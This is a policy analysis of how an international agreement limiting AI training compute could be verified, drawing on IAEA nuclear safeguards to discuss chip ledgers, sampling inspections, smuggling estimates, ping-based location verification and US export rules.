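The IAEA has had to decide how much missing nuclear material is cause for concern. Its safeguards glossary sets the significant quantity, the rough amount needed for one bomb, at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. These amounts allow for losses in manufacture. Setting them took judgement as well as physics. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued in 1995 that a skilled designer would need only a fraction of these amounts.

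The agency also sets timeliness goals for how soon it should detect that a significant quantity is missing. They depend roughly on how long it would take to turn the material into bomb parts. The standard goal is one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is ready to use, three months if the material is still in used reactor fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium.

A compute counterpart has to combine the amount with the time, because a few chips running for a long time can do the same work as many chips running briefly. The number of hidden chips that matters is

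chips = F ÷ (s × u × t)

where F is the size of the smallest forbidden run in FLOP, s is a chip's peak speed, u is its utilisation and t is the time available in seconds. The chips in the example each do 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s. A run of 10^24 FLOP would therefore take about 29,000 chip-days, which is the closest equivalent to a significant quantity under the MIRI draft.

| Smallest forbidden run | Chips needed to finish in 90 days | Chips needed to finish in a year | Time needed by the hidden warehouse (20,000 chips) |
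|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 80 | 35 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 790 | 14 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 7,900 | 145 days |

The verifier needs to detect hidden chips before they can finish the forbidden run, because the operator can copy the weights as soon as the run ends. Wasil and colleagues ask for detection before a country gains any meaningful advantage. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP, monthly checks could expose the warehouse well before the run ended. If it were 10^24, even weekly checks might be too slow, so the verifier would have to notice that 20,000 chips were missing, or that somebody was fitting out a warehouse, before the machines were switched on.

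A cautious limit on training therefore makes detection much harder. With the draft's main limit of 10^24 FLOP and a register that countries update every 90 days, the verifier would have to detect about 320 hidden chips between one update and the next. According to the draft, data centres with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, but it is unclear whether this holds for 1,000, and finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Enforcing the limit thus depends on finding clusters that may be too small to detect.

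Baker and colleagues set themselves an easier task by considering only the use of thousands of chips for several months. In 90 days, 5,000 of the example's chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is close to the EU's threshold and 16 times the MIRI limit. A verifier could be reasonably confident in an agreement at that level well before it could be as confident in the MIRI draft, but the agreement would permit more powerful models.

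### Compute as a stand-in for capability

All these thresholds are based on the assumption that a model trained with more compute is more capable, and therefore more dangerous. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that this relationship is too uncertain and changes too fast to be a basis for regulation. Developers can improve a model without a larger training run by using better data or letting it run longer on each question. They also keep finding more efficient ways to train.

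Researchers have tried to measure gains in training efficiency. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds every year. After three years, a developer could match a model trained with 10^24 FLOP using about 4 × 10^22 FLOP. To keep the same level of protection, the verifier would have to lower the cluster limit at the same rate, so a limit of 16 H100s would fall to one in about two and a half years. Progress can also come in jumps. The same research attributes a 7.2-fold saving to one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models.

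The true rate may differ for large and small runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) attributes most of the gain between 2012 and 2023 to the switch to the transformer, and finds that this gain grows with the size of the run. It concludes that progress for small models has been much slower than people assumed. If so, limits on small clusters might last longer than the threefold figure implies. But this finding concerns past inventions, and a new one could help small runs more.

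One reply to the objection is to let thresholds fall. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change a limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the United States and China would both have to agree to keep the change beyond 30 days. The draft would also restrict research on better training methods. Its authors dislike this restriction, but they think that without it the limits would fall until they covered ordinary consumer computers.

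France and Germany argued in 2025 for raising the EU's threshold to spare local companies, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP within months and that the Commission hadn't committed to a change. Raising the EU's threshold is compatible with lowering the threshold in an agreement to keep everyone below a fixed level of danger, because the two have different purposes. The EU wants to pick out the most advanced models, so its threshold should rise as the leading developers use more compute. The agreement's threshold needs to fall as training becomes more efficient.

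Another response is to regulate capabilities directly. The EU does this in part. The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced models, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model isn't that capable. The MIRI authors would also prefer to limit capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Capability tests also require access to the model, so they can't reveal one that a developer trained in secret, although they can correct a compute threshold for models the verifier already knows about.

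New York's original law identified the developers it covered by what they spent on compute. The state agreed to replace this part of its test with a revenue requirement of $500 million, as Loring (2026) explains in *New York's RAISE Act*, so that it applies to the company rather than the model. Revenue appears in audited accounts and doesn't depend on algorithms. But a company with high revenue may do nothing dangerous, and California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and require further legislation. A revenue test would also miss a government laboratory that has no revenue. To cover such a laboratory before it trains a model, a rule would have to be based on its hardware, and a verifier would have to be able to count the chips.

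## Counting chips from factory to rack

An AI chip passes through only a few factories on its way to a data centre, and each handles something a verifier could count. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, consider computing hardware easier to control than the other main inputs to AI, data and algorithms, because it is physical. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because a developer may be able to spread a training run over many small sites. They suggest establishing where every chip is at a starting date and keeping track of them all from then on. New chips can enter such a system at the factory, but the millions already in use are a bigger problem.

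### What there is to count at each step

At the design stage there are no chips to count, but the verifier needs the designer's parts list to interpret every later count. Nvidia's Blackwell chip, for instance, joins two logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic) to eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, according to Epoch AI. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains that Google leaves the physical design and manufacturing orders for its TPUs to another company, Broadcom. Broadcom's books therefore hold a second record of how many TPUs Google bought.

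Factories print many dies at once on a silicon disc, or wafer. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes dies for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, the four leading American designers. Wafers are easy to count, but most aren't used for AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that the four designers used about 11% of the world's most advanced wafer capacity in 2024 and 2025, while the rest went into phones, personal computers and other products. A verifier at the factory would have to pick out the AI wafers and allow for the dies on them that don't work.

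Counting high-bandwidth memory is more informative because almost all of it goes into AI chips. Outside China, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it. The next step, packaging, joins the memory stacks to the logic dies on a thin layer of silicon wiring. TSMC also does this for the American designers, who use 80–85% of its capacity for this method. Packaging produces a finished chip, so it is the natural place to start a chip ledger.

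More companies handle the chips after packaging. Firms such as Supermicro, Dell and Asus build them into servers, which then travel to buyers directly or through resellers. These firms could record which chips went into which server, but the records are reliable only if the people who keep them are. US prosecutors accuse several Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a company that was sending the servers on to China, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Once the operator installs the servers in racks, inspectors can compare serial numbers with the delivery records.

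| Step | What a verifier can count | Self-designed American chips, such as TPUs | Chips designed and made in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer fabrication | Wafers, working dies and rejects | Yes, with access to TSMC | Only with access to SMIC, the main Chinese factory |
| High-bandwidth memory | Stacks | Yes, at three foreign or American suppliers | In part; some chips use other memory |
| Packaging | Finished chips | Yes, with access to TSMC | Only with access to Huawei's packaging partners |
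| Server assembly | Chips in each server | Yes, but more companies are involved | Only with access to domestic firms |
| Installation | Chips in racks | Only with the operator's consent | Only with the operator's consent |

Chips that developers design themselves are a small problem at the manufacturing stage. Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs come from the same manufacturer, so inspectors there could count both. China's supply chain is also narrow, with SMIC making logic dies and CXMT and XMC making high-bandwidth memory, but the verifier would not have an outsider's records there.

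Foreign suppliers' records have so far covered some of China's chip production, because many of Huawei's Ascend chips contain foreign parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of such parts this year. After that, the suppliers' records will cover less and less of Huawei's production.

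Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 also shows how badly a memory count alone could mislead. It breaks down Huawei's output of about 1.5 million Ascends by the memory inside them:

| Ascend model | Memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | A slower kind, not high-bandwidth memory | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign stacks | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
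| 950DT | Smuggled foreign stacks | 80,000 |

A verifier who counted every stack leaving the two Chinese factories would account for 16% of the chips. The 950PR is better suited to inference, but it can still do the arithmetic training requires.

### Monitoring components in Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran shows how inspectors can monitor parts as well as finished machines. A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it in a rotor, which consists of thin tubes and, in some models, flexible joints called bellows. Iran declared its stock of rotor tubes and bellows, along with the equipment that made them. The IAEA then counted the parts and monitored production, under terms meant to run for 20 years. Iran could not build a secret centrifuge hall without rotors, so counting them limited the size of any such hall.

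For AI chips, the closest equivalent to the centrifuge rotor is the stack of high-bandwidth memory, or a place on a packaging line. But a rotor has no substitute, and Huawei found one for high-bandwidth memory by accepting a slower chip. A compute agreement would therefore also need to count logic dies, since no AI chip works without them.

Iran also shows what happens when monitoring stops. It stopped sharing recordings from the IAEA's cameras in February 2021 and had many of the cameras removed in June 2022. The IAEA has since said that it lost track of how many centrifuges, rotors and bellows Iran made and can't restore that knowledge. If a chip factory shut inspectors out for six months, the verifier would similarly lose track of how many chips the factory made and would have to start again with a new stock-take.

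### The chip ledger

A chip ledger is ordinary stock-keeping. For any factory, site or country over a given period,

closing stock = opening stock + chips made + chips received − chips shipped − chips destroyed

Suppose the example site starts a quarter with 100,000 chips and makes none. It receives 6,000, sends 2,000 faulty ones back to the manufacturer and destroys 500 under supervision. It should then hold 103,500. If inspectors find 103,180, then 320 are missing, which is enough to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 90 days.

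In nuclear safeguards, "material unaccounted for" is the gap between the recorded stock and the stock that inspectors find. For whole items, such as sealed fuel rods, the gap should be zero, and any other figure needs an explanation. For powders and liquids, the IAEA checks whether measurement errors could account for the gap.

Finished chips are counted individually, so measurement error can't explain the 320 missing ones, but a clerical mistake could. Epoch AI (2026) reported making such a mistake in its estimate of who owns the world's chips, when it failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips properly from the category for other owners. This inflated the world total by around 1 million H100-equivalents (5%), ten times the size of the example site.

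A chip factory is harder to audit because nobody knows in advance how many dies will work. For example, a factory might process 10,000 wafers in a quarter, each with room for 60 dies, and put two working dies in each chip. If half of the 600,000 dies work, the factory has enough for 150,000 chips. The verifier's estimate of the yield has a standard error of two percentage points, or 6,000 chips. If the verifier raises an alarm only when the declared output is more than two standard errors, or 12,000 chips, below its estimate, an honest factory would set off a false alarm in about 2% of quarters.

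If the factory declares 130,000 chips, the shortfall is 20,000, exactly enough to fill the hidden warehouse, and the verifier should investigate. If it declares 141,000, the shortfall is only 9,000, which bad luck could explain.

An operator who understands this could take 10,000 chips in each of two quarters and stay under the limit both times. The verifier can counter this by adding the quarters together. If the errors in its two yield estimates are independent, they partly cancel, and the combined limit is about 17,000 chips, low enough to detect the missing 20,000. But if the verifier has misjudged the yield in the same direction both times, for instance because the factory misled it about the process, the errors add up, and the limit rises to 24,000, too high to detect the theft.

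Die yield is also unknown for Chinese factories. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC gets substantially fewer good dies per wafer than TSMC on comparable processes. It also cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from the start of the wafer to the finished package, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. At a steady million chips a year, an eight-month process would have roughly 670,000 unfinished chips in the line at any time, compared with 250,000 for a three-month process. The factory has started these chips but can't yet show them to anyone, so the verifier has to count unfinished stock too.

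Two checks could shrink the uncertainty. The factory could keep its rejected dies until inspectors have checked them, so that all 600,000 dies must be accounted for, either in chips or as rejects. The verifier could also compare the declared output with the memory that the factory received. At eight stacks per chip, a factory that made 150,000 chips but declared 130,000 would have used 1.2 million stacks, while its declared output would account for only 1.04 million. Packages that failed could explain some of the missing 160,000 stacks, but probably not all of them. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes using component supplies in this way to check estimates of chip sales.

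### Gaps in real ledgers

According to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI quotes, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia's own catalogue of Megaspeed's sites covered the equivalent of only about 86,000. That leaves about 50,000 chips, or 37%, without a known location. Some might have been in storage or in transit. Epoch AI says it is possible that none of them reached China, and nobody has proved that any did.

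In 2024 and 2025, Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with large-scale smuggling. Countries also classify and value goods differently, so such a mismatch is a reason to investigate but does not prove smuggling.

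### Checking a sample

Nobody needs to read every serial number at a large site to test a declaration. If a fraction p of the declared chips are missing, fake or of the wrong model, a randomly chosen chip is sound with probability 1 − p, and k randomly chosen chips are all sound with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of finding at least one defect is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Defects among 100,000 declared chips | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
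|---|---|
| 10,000 (10%) | 29 |
| 1,000 (1%) | 299 |
| 320 (0.32%) | 935 |
| 100 (0.1%) | 2,995 |

The number of checks needed depends far more on the percentage of defects than on the size of the site. At a site with a million chips, 299 checks would still give 95% confidence of catching a 1% defect rate, but 1% would then be 10,000 chips. A verifier who wants to catch a fixed amount of hidden computing therefore has to check more chips at bigger sites. The verifier also has to base the number of checks on the smallest serious violation. If only 100 chips are missing from the example site, 299 checks have about a 26% chance of revealing it.

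The formula assumes that the verifier chooses the chips at random, after the operator has submitted its list, and can recognise a defect. The same method works for rejected dies at a factory. To hide 12,000 chips in the earlier example, the operator has to pass off 24,000 good dies as rejects. If it uses those dies and replaces them in the reject pile with scrap silicon, 7.4% of the pile consists of substitutes, and testing 39 random dies gives a 95% chance of finding at least one.

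Sampling from the declaration can't reveal chips that aren't on it. If the example site runs 110,000 chips and declares 100,000, every serial number on the list will still match a chip at the site. To find the undeclared chips, inspectors would have to choose random positions in the racks and look each chip up in the list. One position in eleven would hold an undeclared chip, so 32 picks would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. Neither method would reveal the hidden warehouse.

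### The opening stock-take

The opening stock is the only figure in a chip ledger that can't come from events the verifier saw, because those chips were made and sold before anyone kept a common register. Later figures can come from factory shipments, deliveries or inspections that the verifier observed. An operator that leaves 20,000 chips out of its first declaration can therefore keep them hidden without falsifying any later entry.

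A verifier can reconstruct the past if the state helps, as the IAEA did in South Africa. South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before joining the NPT in 1991. It declared its stock of nuclear material that autumn, but President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the bombs only in 1993. South Africa gave the IAEA years of operating records from its enrichment plant and let inspectors visit former weapons sites. The agency used the records to work out how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made, and concluded that the declared amount was consistent with that figure.

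North Korea, by contrast, declared in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium once, in 1990. The IAEA's samples contradicted that declaration. They indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, so it probably had more than it had declared, but they couldn't establish how much more. When the agency asked to inspect two sites that it suspected of holding waste from this work, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the NPT.

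Inspectors counting chips would have less physical evidence than those counting plutonium. They can tell from chemical traces when plutonium was separated, but examining one chip in a warehouse tells them nothing about the thousand others from the same batch. As in South Africa, they would depend more on paperwork: factory output records, sales invoices, old delivery notes and repair records.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents early this year, and Epoch AI's later figures imply around 20 million at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, about 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. Five American companies hold most of the compute, so an inventory that started with those companies' records could cover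 a large share of the world's chips.

These figures are estimates based on financial reports, press coverage and analysts. Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two. *AI Chip Sales* leaves out smaller chip designers and doesn't subtract retired chips. Its figures for Nvidia are the most certain because Nvidia publishes the most data. For Trainium2, which Amazon designs itself, Epoch AI had to start from two large data centres with about 1.3 million chips between them, known partly from satellite images. It guessed that these were about half of the total, and estimated 2 to 3 million chips overall.

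Estimates for Huawei differ even more. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 of Huawei's two main Ascend models and the brokerage Bernstein 700,000, while the US Commerce Department gave a figure of 200,000 for all Ascends. You et al. suspect that the department counted only chips made entirely within China. If so, the fourfold gap comes largely from different definitions of which chips to include, and an agreement would have to settle on one before counting began.

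Smuggled chips are even harder to count, because the people who hold them have a reason to keep them off any list. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It based this figure on two estimates. The first adds up the smuggling reported in indictments and news investigations, which comes to almost 300,000, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the likely number of Chinese dealers by the likely volume of each. The medians, about 530,000 and 700,000, are reasonably close, but the two estimates aren't fully independent because some cases supply evidence for both.

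The range is wide mainly because it depends on an assumption about what share of smuggling ever becomes public. Epoch AI's central guess is 25%, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it allows for anything from 10% to 80%.

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
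| ChinaTalk | Cumulative | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

These estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from the same study. Some of the underlying evidence is also thin. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, and the sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

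Documents alone reveal very little chip diversion. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, and says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. The Supermicro case involves nearly 200 times as much money. *Tracking AI Chips*, a study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also says the exact volume is unknown, and points to remote location checks as a source of leads.

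To find existing chips, Scher and colleagues would combine mandatory reporting and supply-chain records with intelligence work, short-notice inspections and whistleblower tips. The hidden warehouse's 20,000 chips are 0.1% of a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, so even a count accurate to within 1% could miss ten such warehouses.

Chips from before the register would make up a shrinking share of the world's computing power if the total stock kept growing. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the stock grew at that rate, these chips would make up 40% of it a year after the register opened and 16% after two years. But a limit of 10^24 FLOP doesn't grow with the stock, so developers could still use old chips to exceed it.

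The longer governments wait to start counting AI chips, the more chips the first count will have to cover. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the world's stock at the start of the year. Even before they agree on any limits, governments could keep the number of unrecorded chips from growing by having factories record the serial number and first buyer of every AI chip they make from now on.

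## Confirming where the chips are

A record of first buyers goes out of date as soon as one of them moves or resells its chips. In AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said US export officials have no reliable way to know where chips end up after export. Location verification is any method of confirming where a chip is. Most research on it aims to catch smuggling into China, but a verifier could use the same methods to check that a developer's chips stay at their declared site between inspections.

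### How a ping limits the distance

An internet address is weak evidence of a chip's location. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's advanced B300 chips on internet addresses that appeared to be in China, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*. Lava warned that the chips might be elsewhere, with their traffic routed through China. Similar routing could make a chip in China appear to be in Singapore. Satellite positioning (GPS) is much more precise, but it is easier to fake than methods based on signal delay, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips*.

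Ping-based location verification measures this delay in three steps:

1. A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the public key on record for that chip.

Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the reply in advance. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km/s, and the signal has to go both ways, so a round trip of t seconds gives

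maximum distance in km = 200,000 × t ÷ 2

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 km and the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark. It is probably much closer, since cables rarely run straight and the equipment along the way adds delay. An operator can make a chip look further away by delaying the reply, but it can't make the signal exceed its maximum speed. A 10-millisecond reply to a landmark in Singapore therefore rules out mainland China but not Malaysia. Replies to several landmarks narrow the area further.

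The verifier has to make cautious assumptions about signal speed and signing time. Radio signals travel at nearly 300,000 km/s, so if the operator could use a radio link, the safe limit for a 10-millisecond round trip is 1,500 km. If the verifier subtracts 5 milliseconds for signing and the operator finds a way to sign in 1 millisecond, the chip could be 400 km further away than the verifier thinks.

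At the example site, a landmark in the same town might get replies within 1 millisecond. This puts the chips within 100 km of the landmark if the signal travels by fibre, or 150 km if it travels by radio, and rules out the warehouse 300 km away. Reply times to a landmark 500 km from the site might not distinguish the two places. Export officials can manage with a few landmarks in each region, but a verifier confirming that chips are at one site needs a landmark close to it.

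The landmarks also have to be honest. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) warns that traditional delay-based methods focus on reducing noise and are very vulnerable to cheating. It proposes signed pings and a way to combine measurements that works even if a large share of participants are dishonest. This would be useful to the United States and China, since neither would trust landmarks run only by the other.

Even an accurate ping doesn't show which building a chip is in, who is using it or what it is computing. A chip that doesn't reply may be broken, in storage, disconnected or somewhere else. If 1% of the example site's chips are offline on an ordinary day, that is 1,000 chips, about three times the 320 that could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. The verifier would need a rule for chips that don't reply, such as requiring the operator to show an inspector any chip that has been offline for a week.

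### The CSET comparison

The CSET study, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, judges methods of locating chips by whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise listed five categories in an interview with Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?*: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, pings and methods that infer a chip's position from the networks it connects to. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. All the others fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy.

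The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how many diverted chips pings and inspections would each find per dollar. Inspections never found more than pings. CSET describes the cost of location verification as "feasible but non-trivial".

This ranking may not hold for a developer's own site, because the simulation concerns exported chips, which can be scattered across many buyers and countries. At the example site, all the declared chips are in one place, so inspectors can check a random sample of a few hundred in a single visit. Pings would be most useful between visits.

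CSET recommends a central ping system, with physical inspections to follow up on leads from it. Regulators would at first let each company choose its own method. After a testing period, they could require whichever method worked best or continue to let companies choose. One body would be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after it changed owners. This could be the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, the chip designers or a trusted third party. CSET also recommends that a certified third party run the landmarks and the servers that collect reports, to avoid conflicts of interest.

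According to the study, location verification should generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but its shortcomings limit its value and have received too little attention. Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know how much smuggling the added cost would deter. Investigating leads also takes staff, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau's resources as extremely constrained.

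### The Chip Security Act and two related bills

The US Congress is close to requiring location verification for exported chips. On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to put the Chip Security Act and two related bills into the final version of the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The three bills are not yet law because Congress still has to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

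Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips exported to or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must, "to the maximum extent practicable", make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. It can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic on-site audits also count. Pings are therefore one of several options the department could choose.

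Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal experience, objects that "periodic" audits could be announced in advance, giving an operator time to move incriminating equipment out. The objection is sound, and the IAEA makes short-notice visits for the same reason. The department could fix this when it writes the detailed rules.

The other two bills deal with supply. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. The Match Act would further restrict sales of chipmaking machines, first through negotiations with allies and then through American controls that apply abroad.

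None of the three would help a verifier much with self-developed compute. The Chip Security Act applies to chips in foreign countries, so it would not cover Colossus 2 in Tennessee. It would cover an American company's own data centre abroad, or a foreign developer's site that uses Nvidia chips, but not Z.ai's.

### The November export rule

A rule that took effect on 19 November extends American export controls to cover who uses chips remotely, as well as where the chips go. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

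The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. Each chip in the example scores 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so 750 of them reach the threshold. UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers* reports that TechCrunch's estimate for Nvidia's H100 is also about 750. At 40% utilisation, 750 of these chips would complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 39 days. The rule could therefore hinder training on the scale of the leading developers, but a Chinese company could still rent enough chips to exceed the limit in the MIRI draft.

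National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that splitting capacity between sites doesn't avoid the threshold if the sites share workloads. If a foreign data centre starts serving a restricted company above the threshold after the chips are delivered, its owner or operator needs permission. Exporters are expected to keep records of the data centre's customer checks, and a refusal to provide enough information is a warning sign that they must resolve before shipping. Data centres that already provide such services have 90 days from the effective date to get a licence.

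This fills part of the gap in supplier checks on rented compute, but it still relies on cloud companies to investigate their own customers. It may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had advised that its regulations didn't cover the service of providing computing capacity. The bureau had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access.

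For developers that design their own chips, the provisions on chip factories matter more. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), factories and packaging companies anywhere in the world need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the designer is "approved" or "authorized". Only designers based in Taiwan or in two groups of countries that the rule favours can become "authorized", which excludes those based in Israel. So when a foreign developer has its own design made at TSMC, the regulator learns of the developer through the factory. A Chinese developer that uses a Chinese factory doesn't have to depend on TSMC's compliance.

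### Objections from chip makers and China

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the Chip Security Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia staff privately told him the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for confirmation.

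Eastland reported that on 30 November Nvidia announced it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. The announcement makes it hard to argue that tracking Nvidia's chips is infeasible, but it doesn't show that the software would work against an operator determined to deceive it.

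Opponents also expect tracking to drive buyers away from American chips. A former congressman argues this in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). He voted in 1998 to put communications satellites under the same export rules as weapons, and says that foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He adds that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. Tracking can't explain that rise, because the law didn't yet require it. Still, some buyers may prefer untracked chips if only American chips must be tracked. An agreement that covered every country's chips would remove that reason to buy elsewhere.

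Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale and that location means little by itself, since a chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. CSET's cost findings partly answer the first objection, and occasional pings require far less than continuous tracking. The second objection holds for rented chips, but at a developer's own site the owner and the user are the same, so the remaining uncertainty is what the chips compute.

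China mainly worries that American intelligence could also use a tracking feature to get into the chips. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Signing a random number doesn't give anyone control of a chip, but a buyer who can't read the firmware can't easily confirm that the firmware does nothing else. China and the United States would probably both insist on examining the code as part of any agreement.

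### When the operator controls the keys

A quick, correctly signed reply proves that the signing key is near the landmark. It proves that the chip is there only if no copy of the key exists outside the chip. A developer that buys chips from Nvidia would need Nvidia's help or a difficult physical attack to extract the chips' keys. A developer that designs its own chips, as Google and Huawei do, could keep a copy of each key when the chip is made.

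If the operator of the example site had designed its own chips, it could move 20,000 of them to the warehouse and leave behind a small computer loaded with their keys. The computer would answer every ping on time, so the landmark would report that all 100,000 chips were present. CSET's proposal to have a third party run the landmarks wouldn't prevent this, because the measurements would be accurate.

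| Safeguard | What it can show | How the operator might defeat it | Use on chips made in the operator's own country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys that a third party registers at the factory | The key is near the landmark | Copy keys through a hidden weakness in the chip | Needs access to the domestic factory |
| A module that the verifier builds and attaches | The module is near the landmark | Separate the module from the chip | Needs permission to install it |
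| Seals on servers or racks | Nobody has opened them since the last visit | Forge a seal, or break one and blame a repair | Needs access to the site |
| Physical checks | The chip is in the building that day | Move chips between visits | Needs access to the site |

A third party could hold the keys and load them into the chips, but anyone who hacked or bribed it could then impersonate the chips. It would be safer for each chip to generate its own secret key at the packaging plant and release only the matching public key, which the verifier would record. Nobody would then need to hold the secret key. The designer could still build in a hidden way to read it, so the verifier would have to examine the chip's design and every firmware update. Developers would resist this because the designs are trade secrets.

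With added hardware, the designer would no longer hold the key. US authorities have hidden tracking devices in some high-risk chip shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). But a tracker in a crate stops being useful once somebody unpacks the chips. A permanent module would have to break visibly when removed, or the chip would have to be unable to work without it. With eight chips per server and one module per server, the example site would need 12,500 modules.

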